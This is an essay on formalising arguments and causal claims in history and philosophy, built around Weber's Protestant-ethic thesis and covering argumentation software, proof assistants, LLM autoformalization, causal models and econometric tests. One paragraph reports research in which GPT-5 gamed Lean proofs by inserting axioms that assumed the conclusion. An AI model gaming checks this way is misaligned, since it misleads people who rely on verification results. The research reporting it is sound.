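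Suppose a critic adds argument D, which cites passages where Baxter seems to condemn the pursuit of wealth itself, and that C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the procedure, which starts from unattacked arguments, accepts nothing. Dung also defined a more permissive procedure, which looks for the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and counter every attack from outside. Here there are two such sets, A with C and B with D, which reasonably represent a dispute between two consistent readings of Baxter.

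The computation is trivial for four arguments but helpful for forty, when people lose track of which objections have been answered. But the program takes the attacks as given. Whether Baxter's warnings count against A depends on how his readers understood them, and a person decided this by drawing the arrow from B to A. Without that arrow, A would survive whatever happened to C and D. Researchers have since added strengths of attack and relations of support to Dung's framework, and people have to judge those too.

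### Gödel's ontological argument and other philosophical texts

Philosophers sometimes write arguments that they intend to be deductive. Proof assistants, as programs like Lean are called, have been more useful with these.

In notes from 1970, Kurt Gödel argued that God exists. He left "positive property" undefined but gave axioms for it, such as that necessary existence is positive. He defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property, and concluded that such a being must exist. From 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalised the argument and ran automatic provers on it. They found that a version revised by the logician Dana Scott is valid, and a program showed that its axioms are consistent by finding a model of them.

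Gödel's own version was inconsistent, which scholars had missed for about forty years. A prover called LEO-II found the contradiction, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo explained it in "The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument" (2016). Gödel defines an "essence" of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties, but he leaves out the requirement that the thing has the essence itself. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially implies every other and counts as an essence of everything. Gödel also defines a thing as existing necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something. A thing could therefore exist necessarily only if something were different from itself, which is impossible. But Gödel's axioms imply that necessary existence is a positive property and that any positive property can belong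 to something, so it must be possible for something to exist necessarily. Scott's version includes the requirement that a thing has its own essence.

The provers also confirmed that even Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, a result the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had published in 1987. This result leaves no room for chance or free choice. A philosopher who dislikes it has a reason to give up one of the axioms, but the provers can't determine which one she should give up, or whether necessary existence is a positive property.

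The contradiction in Gödel's argument is probably the best example of a machine finding a serious mistake in an argument outside mathematics. Adding one clause removed the contradiction, which supports those who blame loose writing. But Gödel had done most of the formalising himself, in an argument that is about a page long and largely in symbols.

David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller developed a method for arguments in prose, which they call computational hermeneutics. They translate a text into logic, use provers to test whether the conclusion follows, and use another program to look for countermodels, which are situations where the premises are true and the conclusion false. Then they revise the translation and try again. When they applied the method to an ontological argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe, countermodels to early versions led them to assumptions that Lowe had not stated. They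 follow a principle of charity, by which the better interpretation, other things equal, is the one that makes the author's argument valid and its premises consistent.

This can teach a reader a lot about what an author has to assume. But the validity of the final version is weak evidence that the original argument was good, because the interpreters were aiming for validity. With Weber, charity would be a reason to add the universal law, since it makes his argument valid, but also a reason to leave it out, since it commits him to something false.

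### Wehr's proofs about vague questions

In *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, the computer scientist Dustin Wehr (2015) argues that deductive proofs about public controversies are very hard to write but possible in principle, even when the question is vague, subjective and uncertain. He thinks classical first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not", is enough. Each symbol comes with a plain-language explanation, which only has to be precise enough for the proof to work. Critics can attack a premise or an explanation, and the author can respond with a new proof.

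Wehr's thesis proposal, *Predicate Logic for Rigorous Deductive Argumentation on Subjective and Vague Questions* (2014), includes a proof about Leighton Hay, a man convicted of murder in Canada. The prosecution relied partly on hair clippings in a newspaper, and Wehr derives from his assumptions that this evidence was neutral or in Hay's favour. He doesn't claim that his assumptions are beyond dispute, but he challenges opponents to prove a strong version of the opposite conclusion from assumptions that are equally easy to accept. He then sets out criticisms of his proof and replies to them.

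Wehr thinks people can use logic to trace a complicated disagreement back to its source, and he counts that as progress, though he doesn't expect it to bring those with conflicting ethical beliefs to the same answer. His point is a good reply to the complaint that the universal law in Weber's argument is false. Now that the law is written down, a critic can name the sentence she rejects and ask for a better one, where before she could only say that the step seemed weak.

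Wehr lists tedium among the drawbacks of the approach, and he recommends it mainly for contentious questions in law and public policy where people have plenty of time. His worked examples are also better suited to proof than most history. They include a dispute over sex bias in admissions at Berkeley and the first studies linking smoking to cancer, where much of the argument is about numbers that someone had already collected.

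### What language models do with ordinary prose

Language models could take over the tedious part. In the blog post *Asking the Right Question*, the computer scientist Brando Miranda (2026) proposes that people check whether a formal statement is the one they meant and leave the long argument to Lean. He sees no reason in principle why feelings and relationships, including love, could not be formalised. This division of labour is attractive for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is short and the proof is very long. Miranda adds that people also have to understand the definitions and assumptions. In Weber's case those make up most of the argument, so even a perfect translation would save a historian little reading.

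A sentence can also have more than one acceptable translation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses the sentence "Every student passed some exam." One formula treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. A second treats "passed some exam" as a single property, and a third represents it as having a sufficient grade in some exam. All three are acceptable, but the second provides no way to state *which* exam a student passed, and only the third includes grades. The choice depends on what else the author will want to say, which a translator working sentence by sentence doesn't know.

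Brunello and colleagues also point out that nobody can judge whether a formula is faithful without a list of what its symbols mean in ordinary language. The survey found no study that directly evaluates a model's choice of symbols. Most studies check only whether a solver gets the right answer from the formulas, which sometimes happens even when the formulas are wrong.

Even in mathematics, a translation into code can compile without matching the original statement. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) required translations into Lean to compile and to satisfy two model judges. For one AI agent, the share that passed both tests was 29.5 percentage points lower than the share that compiled. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of those points.

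Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 short logic problems in English, for which a model has to invent all its own symbols and axioms. Each model had to say whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises, and support any "true" or "false" answer with a Lean proof. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, 87–99% of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and conditions. When they could choose their answer freely, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct.

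Kim and colleagues then tried to get the models to cheat. They told each model to prove a given answer, once for "true" and once for "false", and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. The results were worse when a model had to finalize its translation before writing the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms to the translation at the proof stage, although the translation was supposed to stay unchanged. A model judge classified 105 of these cases and found that in 59 the added axioms assumed the conclusion. Lean accepted such proofs, but comparing the files from the two stages was enough to reveal the added axioms.

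DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms later, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion depends on the unstated premise that winning in the host city means winning at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the city and the Games as separate things, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Games, which made premise and conclusion identical and the proof trivial. It answered "true", which was correct, and the model judge did not detect the mistranslation. A historian's summary could easily go wrong in the same way, because a careless paraphrase of Baxter can already contain the conclusion the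 historian later draws from it.

Other researchers have asked models to supply an argument's implicit premises. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reconstruct 3,175 arguments. More than half were written by other models, and some came from debating handbooks and newspaper columns. The model lists the premises and translates them into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. A model judge then compares the reconstruction with the original text and sends it back if it finds an error. On average, about 41% of the premises in a finished reconstruction were implicit in the original.

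One of their examples is an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction relied on a general principle about *any* two practices that prevent such development. It was valid, but the judge objected that the principle would also apply to celibacy, which was clearly not what the author intended. The second reconstruction replaced the principle with two narrower premises. The first premise was that contraception and abortion are relevantly similar if both prevent this development. The second was that if they are relevantly similar and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge accepted this version. An opponent of abortion would reject the first premise, because the two sides disagree about whether the practices are relevantly similar. Like shrinking Weber's universal law, the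 repair narrows a general principle until it covers only the case at hand.

Ryu and colleagues can do this for any argument, because they allow a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". The system therefore aims for a valid reconstruction of every argument that doesn't contain a formal fallacy, so validity no longer separates good arguments from bad ones. *ReviewScore* (2025), an earlier paper by Ryu and others about the arguments in peer reviews, notes that these conditional premises are often trivially true. The reconstruction is useful because it lists the premises, which a person can then examine one by one.

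An expert found 207 of the 209 translations into logic correct, but a model had already tidied up the sentences for translation. Getting from the original prose to those sentences is harder, and the evidence that this step is faithful is mostly the opinion of a model judge, which was right in 89.5% of its comparisons between reconstructions. In the abortion example, the judge called the final version complete even though it leaves out the morning-after pill, which the author mentions as an even closer analogy.

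*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) tested whether adding unstated premises helps a program identify how sentences in short argumentative texts relate. Experts had marked which sentences support or attack which others. The program tried to recover these labels for 420 pairs of sentences, split equally among supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs, by translating the sentences into logic and running a solver. With no added premises, it got at most about 43% right, against 33% for guessing. With up to four intermediate steps from a language model, accuracy rose to 55.5%.

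That result is modest, and the set-up makes it look better than it is, because the researchers told the language model beforehand whether each pair was a case of support or attack and asked for steps that would explain why. The experiment therefore measures how well the program can follow steps written to reach a known answer. In an earlier paper, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), Feng and Hunter also had the model write "unhelpful" premises, which lead from the same starting sentence away from the claim or against it. Since the model can write both kinds on request, its output can't show which of them an author had in mind.

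### How often people agree that one sentence follows from another

To score a translation, researchers rely on people to judge whether the conclusion follows. In natural language inference, a standard task in computing, annotators read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues published a large collection of such pairs, based on captions of everyday photographs. About 57,000 of the pairs were each labelled by five people, and all five agreed on only 58% of these.

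Carelessness explains only some of this disagreement. In "Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski collected about 50 judgements on each of roughly 500 pairs, using a sliding scale. For about a fifth of the pairs, the answers formed two groups, whereas mere noise should have scattered them around one point. Showing people more context did not remove the disagreement. One pair asks whether "Paula swatted the fly" implies that she did it forcefully. Some readers think that swatting is forceful by definition, while others can imagine a lazy swat.

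Yixin Nie and colleagues (2020) collected 100 labels for each of more than 3,000 pairs, chosen because earlier annotators had reached only a bare majority. With 100 labels, the most common answer changed for roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary sentences, because the pairs were chosen to be hard, but it shows that the "correct" label for a hard case can depend on which five people happened to answer.

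Part of the disagreement is about the word "follows". One annotator may require near-certainty while another accepts what would normally be true, the same choice the author faced with Weber's law. Stricter instructions would probably help with that, and Wehr would add that people writing a formal version have to say which standard they are using. Instructions would help less with Paula, where the readers disagree about what swatting is. The annotators were mostly crowd workers judging one short sentence at a time, and the step from Baxter's advice to a merchant's habits is far harder to judge.

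## Causal links between events and how they combine

A historian who connects Baxter's advice to a merchant's habits claims that the advice helped cause them. Philosophers have proposed several tests for such claims, but each gives a definite answer only after somebody has supplied a general law, a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, or a model of the episode. Weber's argument also depends on five causal links in a row, and such a chain can fail even when every link looks sound.

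### Hempel's covering laws

In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), Carl Hempel argued that general laws have "quite analogous functions in history and in the natural sciences" (quoted in Understanding Society, *Hempel after 70 years*, 2012). On his view, explaining an event means deducing it from universal laws and statements about the circumstances, all well supported by evidence. One of his examples is a car radiator that cracks overnight. The owner left the car in the street with the radiator full of water and the lid screwed tight, and the temperature fell well below freezing. The cracking follows from these facts together with laws about how water behaves as it freezes and how much pressure the metal can stand.

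Philosophers call this the covering-law model. A proof checker could verify the deduction about the radiator, and physicists have tested the laws it uses on many other things. Nobody has tested the universal law in Weber's argument that way, and Hempel knew that historians seldom have anything better. He wrote that the usual explanation of why farmers left the Dust Bowl for California in the 1930s relied on something like the claim that populations tend to move to regions with better living conditions, which would be hard to state as an accurate law. He called most historical explanations "explanation sketches", which indicate what evidence to look for but which someone still has to fill in.

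The philosopher William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that filling in a sketch doesn't produce a law. Suppose a historian says that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. When asked for the law, she offers "rulers whose policies harm their countries become unpopular", but she can think of exceptions. She adds the wars, the taxes and the persecution of the Huguenots, and keeps adding details until the law covers only rulers who do exactly what Louis did in exactly his circumstances. Only Louis fits that description, so the law repeats her explanation in general terms. She was also confident of the explanation before she had any law, and she would keep it if someone refuted her first attempts at one.

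Dray thought that historians often explain an action by showing that it was reasonable from the agent's point of view. A believer who longs for a sign of election, and has heard that success in a calling is one, has a good reason to work. Hempel replied that a good reason doesn't explain why somebody acted, because people often don't act on the good reasons they have. The historian has to add that this believer was disposed to act on such reasons, which is again a general claim about behaviour. Dray's kind of explanation does lack something, as Hempel says, but Dray is right that historians can't usually supply it in the form of a law. Hempel later allowed explanations whose laws make an event only probable.

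### Weber's test of objective possibility

In a 1906 essay on the logic of the cultural sciences, Weber proposed a test for causes that works without exact laws. A historian imagines that one event had not happened, or had happened differently, and asks what would probably have followed. If things would have gone differently in the respects that interest her, the event was a cause. Weber called this a judgement of "objective possibility", a term he took from the physiologist Johannes von Kries, whose writings on probability had influenced German lawyers' thinking about liability.

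One of Weber's examples, which he took from the historian Eduard Meyer, is the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. If the Persians had won, they might have ruled Greece through its priests and oracles, and the free intellectual life of Athens might never have developed. The evidence for this is that the Persians supported priestly rule elsewhere, notably in Jerusalem. The historian infers the imagined course of events from comparable real ones.

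Weber also considered an event that fails the test. On 18 March 1848, soldiers were clearing a crowd from the square in front of the royal palace in Berlin when two shots went off. They hit nobody, but people soon built barricades and fought the army in the streets. Weber thought the political situation was already so tense that some other incident would have set off an uprising without the shots, so they triggered the fighting but don't explain why Berlin had a revolution.

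The test still depends on generalisations, since a historian has no other way to work out what a victorious Persia would have done. These generalisations can be rough, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Weber thought a historian could say whether an event favoured an outcome strongly or weakly, but could not express that strength as a number.

### Two models of the Berlin shots

Computer scientists have given this kind of test an exact form. A causal model consists of variables, such as whether a stone hits a bottle, and equations that determine the value of each variable from others. The simplest test, which lawyers call the "but for" test, is to change the supposed cause in the model and check whether the outcome changes.

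The simple but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy didn't cause it to shatter.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better definition in 2001, which Halpern simplified in 2015. One event is an actual cause of another if both happened and, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the first event would have prevented the second. A further clause removes superfluous parts from a cause. Billy's stone never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. The definition therefore counts her throw as a cause, but not his.

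Once someone has written the equations, a program can apply this definition without further help. But two historians could model the events in Berlin differently:

> **Model 1.** Uprising = tension.
>
> **Model 2.** Other incident = tension and no shots. Uprising = tension and (shots or other incident).

Both models predict an uprising whenever there is tension, with or without the shots, and no uprising otherwise. In Model 1 the shots are not a cause, because removing them makes no difference whatever else one holds fixed. In Model 2 the shots are a cause, because no other incident actually took place, and if a program holds that fact fixed and removes the shots, nothing sets off the uprising.

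Either model is defensible. Someone using the second can point out that those particular shots did start the fighting. Someone using the first can reply that "other incident" stands for thousands of things that might have happened, and that she wants to explain why Berlin had a revolution that spring rather than why it began that afternoon. They agree about the facts and about what would have happened otherwise, but they reach opposite verdicts because they chose different variables. Halpern accepts that modelling involves such choices. "Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling" (2010), which he wrote with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, discusses what makes some models better than others but gives no rule that always picks out one.

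Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, that practitioners choose the assumptions behind a causal graph, with no independent guarantee that they are true. In physics a researcher can often work with a nearly closed system and reliable equations, but societies are open to influences from outside any model. They think a causal claim is secure only when several kinds of evidence support the same mechanism. For Berlin, this would mean asking how other crowds behaved that month and what the people on the barricades said about their reasons, neither of which is in the equations.

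### The probability of the whole story

If each link is only probable, a long argument can be much weaker than any of its parts. Weber's six statements have five links between them: from the doctrine to anxiety, from anxiety to the pastors' teaching, from the teaching to methodical work, from that conduct to a general norm, and from the norm to modern capitalism. Let L₁ be the claim that the first link holds, and so on up to L₅. The chain rule for probabilities gives the chance that they all hold:

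> P(L₁ and L₂ and L₃ and L₄ and L₅) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × P(L₃ given L₁ and L₂) × P(L₄ given L₁ to L₃) × P(L₅ given L₁ to L₄)

Suppose each factor is 0.9, meaning that a historian who accepts the story up to any point is 90% confident of the next link. Her confidence in the story falls as each link is added, from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and finally 0.59. If each factor is 0.8, the full story has a probability of 0.33, so she should think at least one link is probably wrong. The five factors would have to average about 0.87 for the full story to have a probability of 0.5.

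These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how probable any of Weber's links is. They also apply only to Weber's account of how modern capitalism arose; that it arose is certain. If his account has a probability of 0.33, the remaining 0.67 is divided among all the other possibilities, including accounts that differ from his at a single link, so his could still be the most probable explanation. Comparing it with its rivals requires likelihood ratios.

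The chain rule is easy to misapply because its factors are conditional probabilities. If the historian considers each of the five links separately and gives each a probability of 0.9, she can't simply multiply these numbers. Each link has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures never coincide, there is a 50% chance that one of them occurs, so the story has a probability of 0.5. If they always coincide, the story has a probability of 0.9. With separate probabilities of 0.8, the story's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

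Weber's links probably tend to fail together. Baxter's writings support both the claim about what pastors taught and the claim about how believers responded, so if Baxter was unusual, both links are weaker. Multiplying the links' probabilities as though they were independent would then underestimate the probability that they all hold. A program can calculate the combined probability under either assumption, and can warn an author who is sure of her conclusion but only fairly sure of each link. It can't determine how the links depend on one another, which the author has to judge from the sources.

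### Why a chain of causes may not connect its ends

Causation is not always transitive, so even if every link in a chain is certain, the first event may not be a cause of the last. In an example Hitchcock discussed in 2001, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him to survive, since without it he would have been in no danger. Halpern's definition of causation gives the same result.

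The boulder both creates the danger and prompts the response that removes it. Weber's argument may have the same structure. Suppose predestination did threaten to make people fatalistic and idle, as its logic implies, and pastors responded by urging them to work. The doctrine would then have caused the teaching, which would have caused the work. But if the teaching only offset the fatalism, these believers worked no harder than they would have without the doctrine. Predestination would then not explain why they were industrious, even though each causal link holds.

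Weber could answer that the teaching did more than restore the old level of effort. That may well be true, but showing that each link holds doesn't establish it. To test it, a historian has to compare the believers with similar people who had never heard the doctrine.

A causal chain can also fail because its middle term changes from one link to the next. In an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a dog bites a man's right hand, so he uses his left to press a button that sets off a bomb. The bite caused him to press the button *with his left hand*, and his pressing the button caused the explosion, but the bite didn't cause the explosion. Weber's links also need a shared middle term. If the pastors' teaching explains why believers worked *methodically*, while the growth of capital depended only on their spending little, the two links don't form a chain.

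### Why detail makes a story convincing

Readers don't usually notice that a story becomes less likely to be true as it gets longer. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

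They found it among professionals too. In 1982 they asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, about three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

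Critics have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and wording did affect the results in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about the health of a group of men. The share of people who rated a combination of two facts as more likely than one of them alone fell from 65% to 25% when the question asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. But historians seldom write in numbers out of 100. A reader who finds "Puritans prospered" unremarkable may be persuaded by a version with anxious believers and kindly pastors, even though the added details can only make it less probable.

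This holds only when the longer account contains everything in the shorter one. A detailed story may be more probable than a brief one with different claims. Detail can also come with evidence. A diary in which a merchant connects his profits with his salvation should make the longer story more probable than it was before. The danger is that an imagined detail affects the reader in much the same way as a documented one.

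### Testing the two ends of Weber's chain

Several economists have skipped the middle steps of Weber's causal chain and asked whether Protestant places became richer. Becker and Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), used records from the 452 counties of Prussia in the 1870s and 1880s. Income tax per head was 9.1% higher in mostly Protestant counties than in mostly Catholic ones.

This could have arisen because richer or poorer places were more likely to become Protestant in the first place. To address this, Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, as what economists call an instrument. The Reformation spread from the town in a roughly circular pattern, so counties further away were less likely to be Protestant. If distance affects prosperity only through religion, they could estimate religion's effect from the differences in religion that distance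 predicts. In support of this assumption, Becker and Woessmann found no relation between distance from Wittenberg and signs of development before 1517, such as schools, universities and trading cities.

"Was Weber Wrong?" concluded that Protestantism made counties more prosperous, probably by raising literacy. Luther wanted every child to be able to read the Bible. In 1871 an entirely Protestant county had a literacy rate about 8 percentage points higher than an entirely Catholic one, or about 10 points higher after adjusting for differences in population. If literacy raises income by about as much as other studies suggest, almost nothing remains for a work ethic to explain.

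Edwards (2016) reanalysed the same data and concluded that, with appropriate instruments, they contradict the literacy explanation. As with the two models of Berlin, researchers using the same records can disagree because they assume different relationships between the variables.

Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, studied a much longer period, using the populations of 272 German cities between 1300 and 1900. Cities usually grew when their economies did, and no better measure exists for so many places. After 1555 princes could impose a religion on their subjects, so most people didn't choose their own. Cantoni compared how much Protestant and Catholic cities grew after the Reformation, allowing for permanent differences between them. Becoming Protestant made a difference of about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

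A finding of no effect means little if the data are too noisy to show one. Cantoni's more detailed estimates are compatible with Protestant cities being at most 22–49% larger than Catholic ones. He considers even this minor, comparing it with earlier estimates that an Atlantic port made a city two to three times as large. But a 49% difference would have seemed large to residents, so the study is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

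The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cantoni measured population over six centuries, whereas Becker and Woessmann measured taxes and occupations near the end of that period, when literacy was probably more useful to industry. Cantoni's estimates also rise towards the end of the nineteenth century, though they remain small and uncertain. But when he looked only at cities that were in Prussia in 1871, he still found no clear effect.

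Neither study is an ideal test of what Weber wrote. He argued mainly from Calvinism and the Puritan sects, while about 94% of Prussian Protestants were Lutheran rather than Calvinist when the two churches merged in 1817. When Cantoni counted only the 21 Calvinist cities as Protestant, he again found no substantial effect, though 21 is a small sample. Weber also thought that capitalism no longer needed religious support once it was established, so Prussia in the 1870s is a late case for testing his argument. Becker and Woessmann acknowledge that scholars disagree about what Weber was trying to explain, and say they are testing the common interpretation that links Protestantism with economic progress.

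Neither dataset records whether believers felt anxious, what their pastors told them or why they worked. The studies therefore barely test the second, third and fourth statements. *Was Weber Wrong?*, a comment on Becker and Woessmann's paper of the same name, notes that their results leave open whether a specifically Protestant work ethic ever existed. Becker and Woessmann accept that such an ethic might have worked partly through education.

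Protestantism could also be linked to economic growth by other routes. Dittmar and Meisenzahl, in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, studied city laws that provided for public goods. Fewer than 55% of Protestant cities adopted such laws, and those with laws in place by 1600 later grew relatively quickly. The laws could help explain, without relying on worry about salvation, why some Protestant cities did well although the average one did not.

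The results at the ends of the chain can also hide a real effect. According to Weber's fifth statement, the new conduct spread to people who did not share the religion. If Catholic merchants picked it up from Protestant competitors, then Catholic cities benefited too, and comparing them with Protestant cities would understate the effect. Whether or not the two groups differ, the comparison doesn't show whether the chain is correct.

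### Watts on understandable stories

There is so little evidence about the middle of the chain that readers have to judge Weber's account of the believers by whether it makes sense to them. In *Common sense and sociological explanations* (2014), Duncan Watts argues that making sense is a poor reason to accept a causal claim, and that sociologists constantly rely on it. He says they explain people's actions by their intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities, and treat the explanation as causal because they can imagine acting the same way. He traces the habit back at least to Weber, who described sociology as interpreting action and thereby explaining its causes, but didn't say how interpretation does this.

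People understand one another by imagining themselves in another person's place. This works well with colleagues and relatives, Watts says, because the situations are familiar and mistakes come to light quickly. He gives three reasons why it works badly for sociologists:

- **The frame problem.** Nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a decision. Shoppers in one experiment bought more German wine when German music was playing, a detail that few people would think to include when imagining the scene. The mind fills in the missing details without noticing that it has done so.
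- **The indeterminacy problem.** Imagining a typical member of a group doesn't show what the group will do. In a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person in a crowd joins a riot once enough others have. Suppose there are 100 people, and the first needs nobody else to have joined, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. Everyone riots. If the second person needs two instead of one, the first riots alone, although the crowds are almost identical.
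- **The outcome problem.** The importance of an event depends on what happens later. Nobody could have described the invention of HTML as the start of the World Wide Web at the time, so an account that describes it in this way already uses knowledge that the people involved lacked.

Historians of capitalism face all three problems, and the third is especially awkward for Weber. A seventeenth-century pastor didn't know he was helping to prepare for modern capitalism, and a historian who does know may notice only the sermons that seem to lead toward it.

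Watts's remedy is to test explanations by their predictions, which can be probabilistic and can be about past events. A researcher builds an explanation from some cases, then checks whether it correctly predicts another case of the same kind that was not used to build it. Watts expects many satisfying explanations to fail this test.

In *Verstehen for Sociology*, Turco and Zuckerman (2017) replied to Watts that understanding people (*verstehen* in German) helps sociologists make better predictions. They argued that he had shown at most that such understanding isn't enough for a causal explanation. It could still improve one, and he hadn't shown that researchers do better without it.

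Their best example comes from psychology. Since the late 1960s, experimenters have divided people into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and found that people cooperate more with their own group. This looked like a reflex that people's reasons couldn't explain. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues considered the situation from a participant's point of view. Group membership was the only thing that everyone knew about everyone else, so it was sensible to expect cooperation within a group. They predicted that the bias would disappear if each person knew her own group but the others didn't know it, and it did.

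Turco and Zuckerman also applied the argument to one of Watts's own experiments. He and his colleagues let people download songs by unknown bands, and showed some of them how often others had chosen each song. Songs that took an early lead became far more popular than the rest, and which songs did so varied from group to group. Turco and Zuckerman point out that the participants were anonymous, so nobody had a reason to avoid a song because everyone else liked it. Outside the laboratory, people often avoid what has become too popular, which is one reason fashions end. Thinking about the participants' situation would have shown how far the result could be generalized.

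In his rejoinder, Watts agreed that sociologists need *verstehen* to find explanations, but he objected to using it to judge them. He supported this objection by pointing out a mistake by Turco and Zuckerman, who had said that putting oneself in people's place shows which of two models to use. They argued that researchers should assume people become more willing to contribute to a public good as others do, but lose interest in matters of taste once something becomes too popular. Watts replied that he and a colleague had already shown mathematically that both patterns can arise in both settings, so researchers have to find out which one applies.

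This distinction settles much of the dispute. Yamagishi's explanation and Weber's account of the anxious believer both started from empathy. Other researchers have reason to believe Yamagishi's explanation because its prediction succeeded, but Weber's account still lacks a comparable test.

Watts goes too far in his argument about events that happened only once. The Beatles succeeded once, he argues, so nobody can observe what would have happened without their background in Liverpool or the affluent teenagers of the 1960s, and an explanation based on these factors can't be causal. By that standard Weber's test of objective possibility is worthless, since it consists of imagining what would have happened otherwise. But a historian of Marathon can also look at how the Persians governed Jerusalem for evidence of what a Persian victory would have meant. Watts's own procedure also allows researchers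 to use an explanation of a single event to make predictions about comparable ones.

Cantoni's 21 Calvinist cities come close to such a test. Weber had drawn mainly on England, New England and the German state of Baden, and his account has the obvious implication that Calvinist cities elsewhere would grow faster than their neighbours. As far as Cantoni could tell, they didn't. Weber's defenders could reply that princes had imposed Calvinism on these cities, while many English Puritans held to their faith under persecution and were more likely to worry about whether God had chosen them for salvation. The prediction tests Weber's account only if the new cases are of the same kind as the old ones, so a historian has to judge whether people whose prince made them Calvinist were similar enough to the Puritans.

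## Software for checking the structure of a narrative

Nobody recorded why most Puritans worked, so readers know the middle steps of Weber's causal chain mainly from his account. From the 1970s on, a few archaeologists and sociologists tried to write accounts like his in a form that a computer could examine. They wanted to separate the facts in a narrative from the inferences, so that gaps and contradictions would be easier to find.

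### Gardin's rewritings

Jean-Claude Gardin, the archaeologist who disagreed with Passeron about formalisation, spent much of his career on computing. His first experiment with reasoning, in 1961, drew on the work of the Assyriologist Paul Garelli, who was reconstructing the trading network of Assyrian merchants settled in Anatolia early in the second millennium BC. Gardin (1996), in *La révolution cognitive et l'archéologie*, recalls that he and Garelli used an IBM 650 to carry out the steps of Garelli's reasoning. They first checked the reasoning on reference data, then applied it to new data to learn more about the network.

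In the late 1970s Gardin turned this into a general programme, which he called logicism. Gardin (2002) explains in *Les modèles logico-discursifs en archéologie* that a logicist rewriting of a publication has two parts. The first is a database of every proposition the author relies on without deriving it from another, including descriptions of the finds, analogies, background knowledge and personal beliefs. The second is a series of steps of the form "from P, the author goes to Q", which lead from the database to the conclusions. Gardin didn't require the steps to be logically valid. He wanted to record the ones the author had actually taken, without the surrounding rhetoric.

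Here is a small example of such a rewriting, with invented tablets:

> **Data.** Tablet A names a merchant called Ashur-idi, who sends tin to Anatolia. Tablet B names an Ashur-idi who owes silver. **Step 1.** The man who sent the tin owed silver. **Step 2.** Tin merchants traded on credit.

In a fluent paragraph, a reader could easily miss that the first step assumes the same name on two tablets refers to one man. The rewriting makes it obvious that there could also have been two merchants called Ashur-idi. Gardin recommended looking for further observations that would rule out some of the possible conclusions. Here, the father's name on both tablets would help. The second step is weak because it generalizes from one merchant to all of them.

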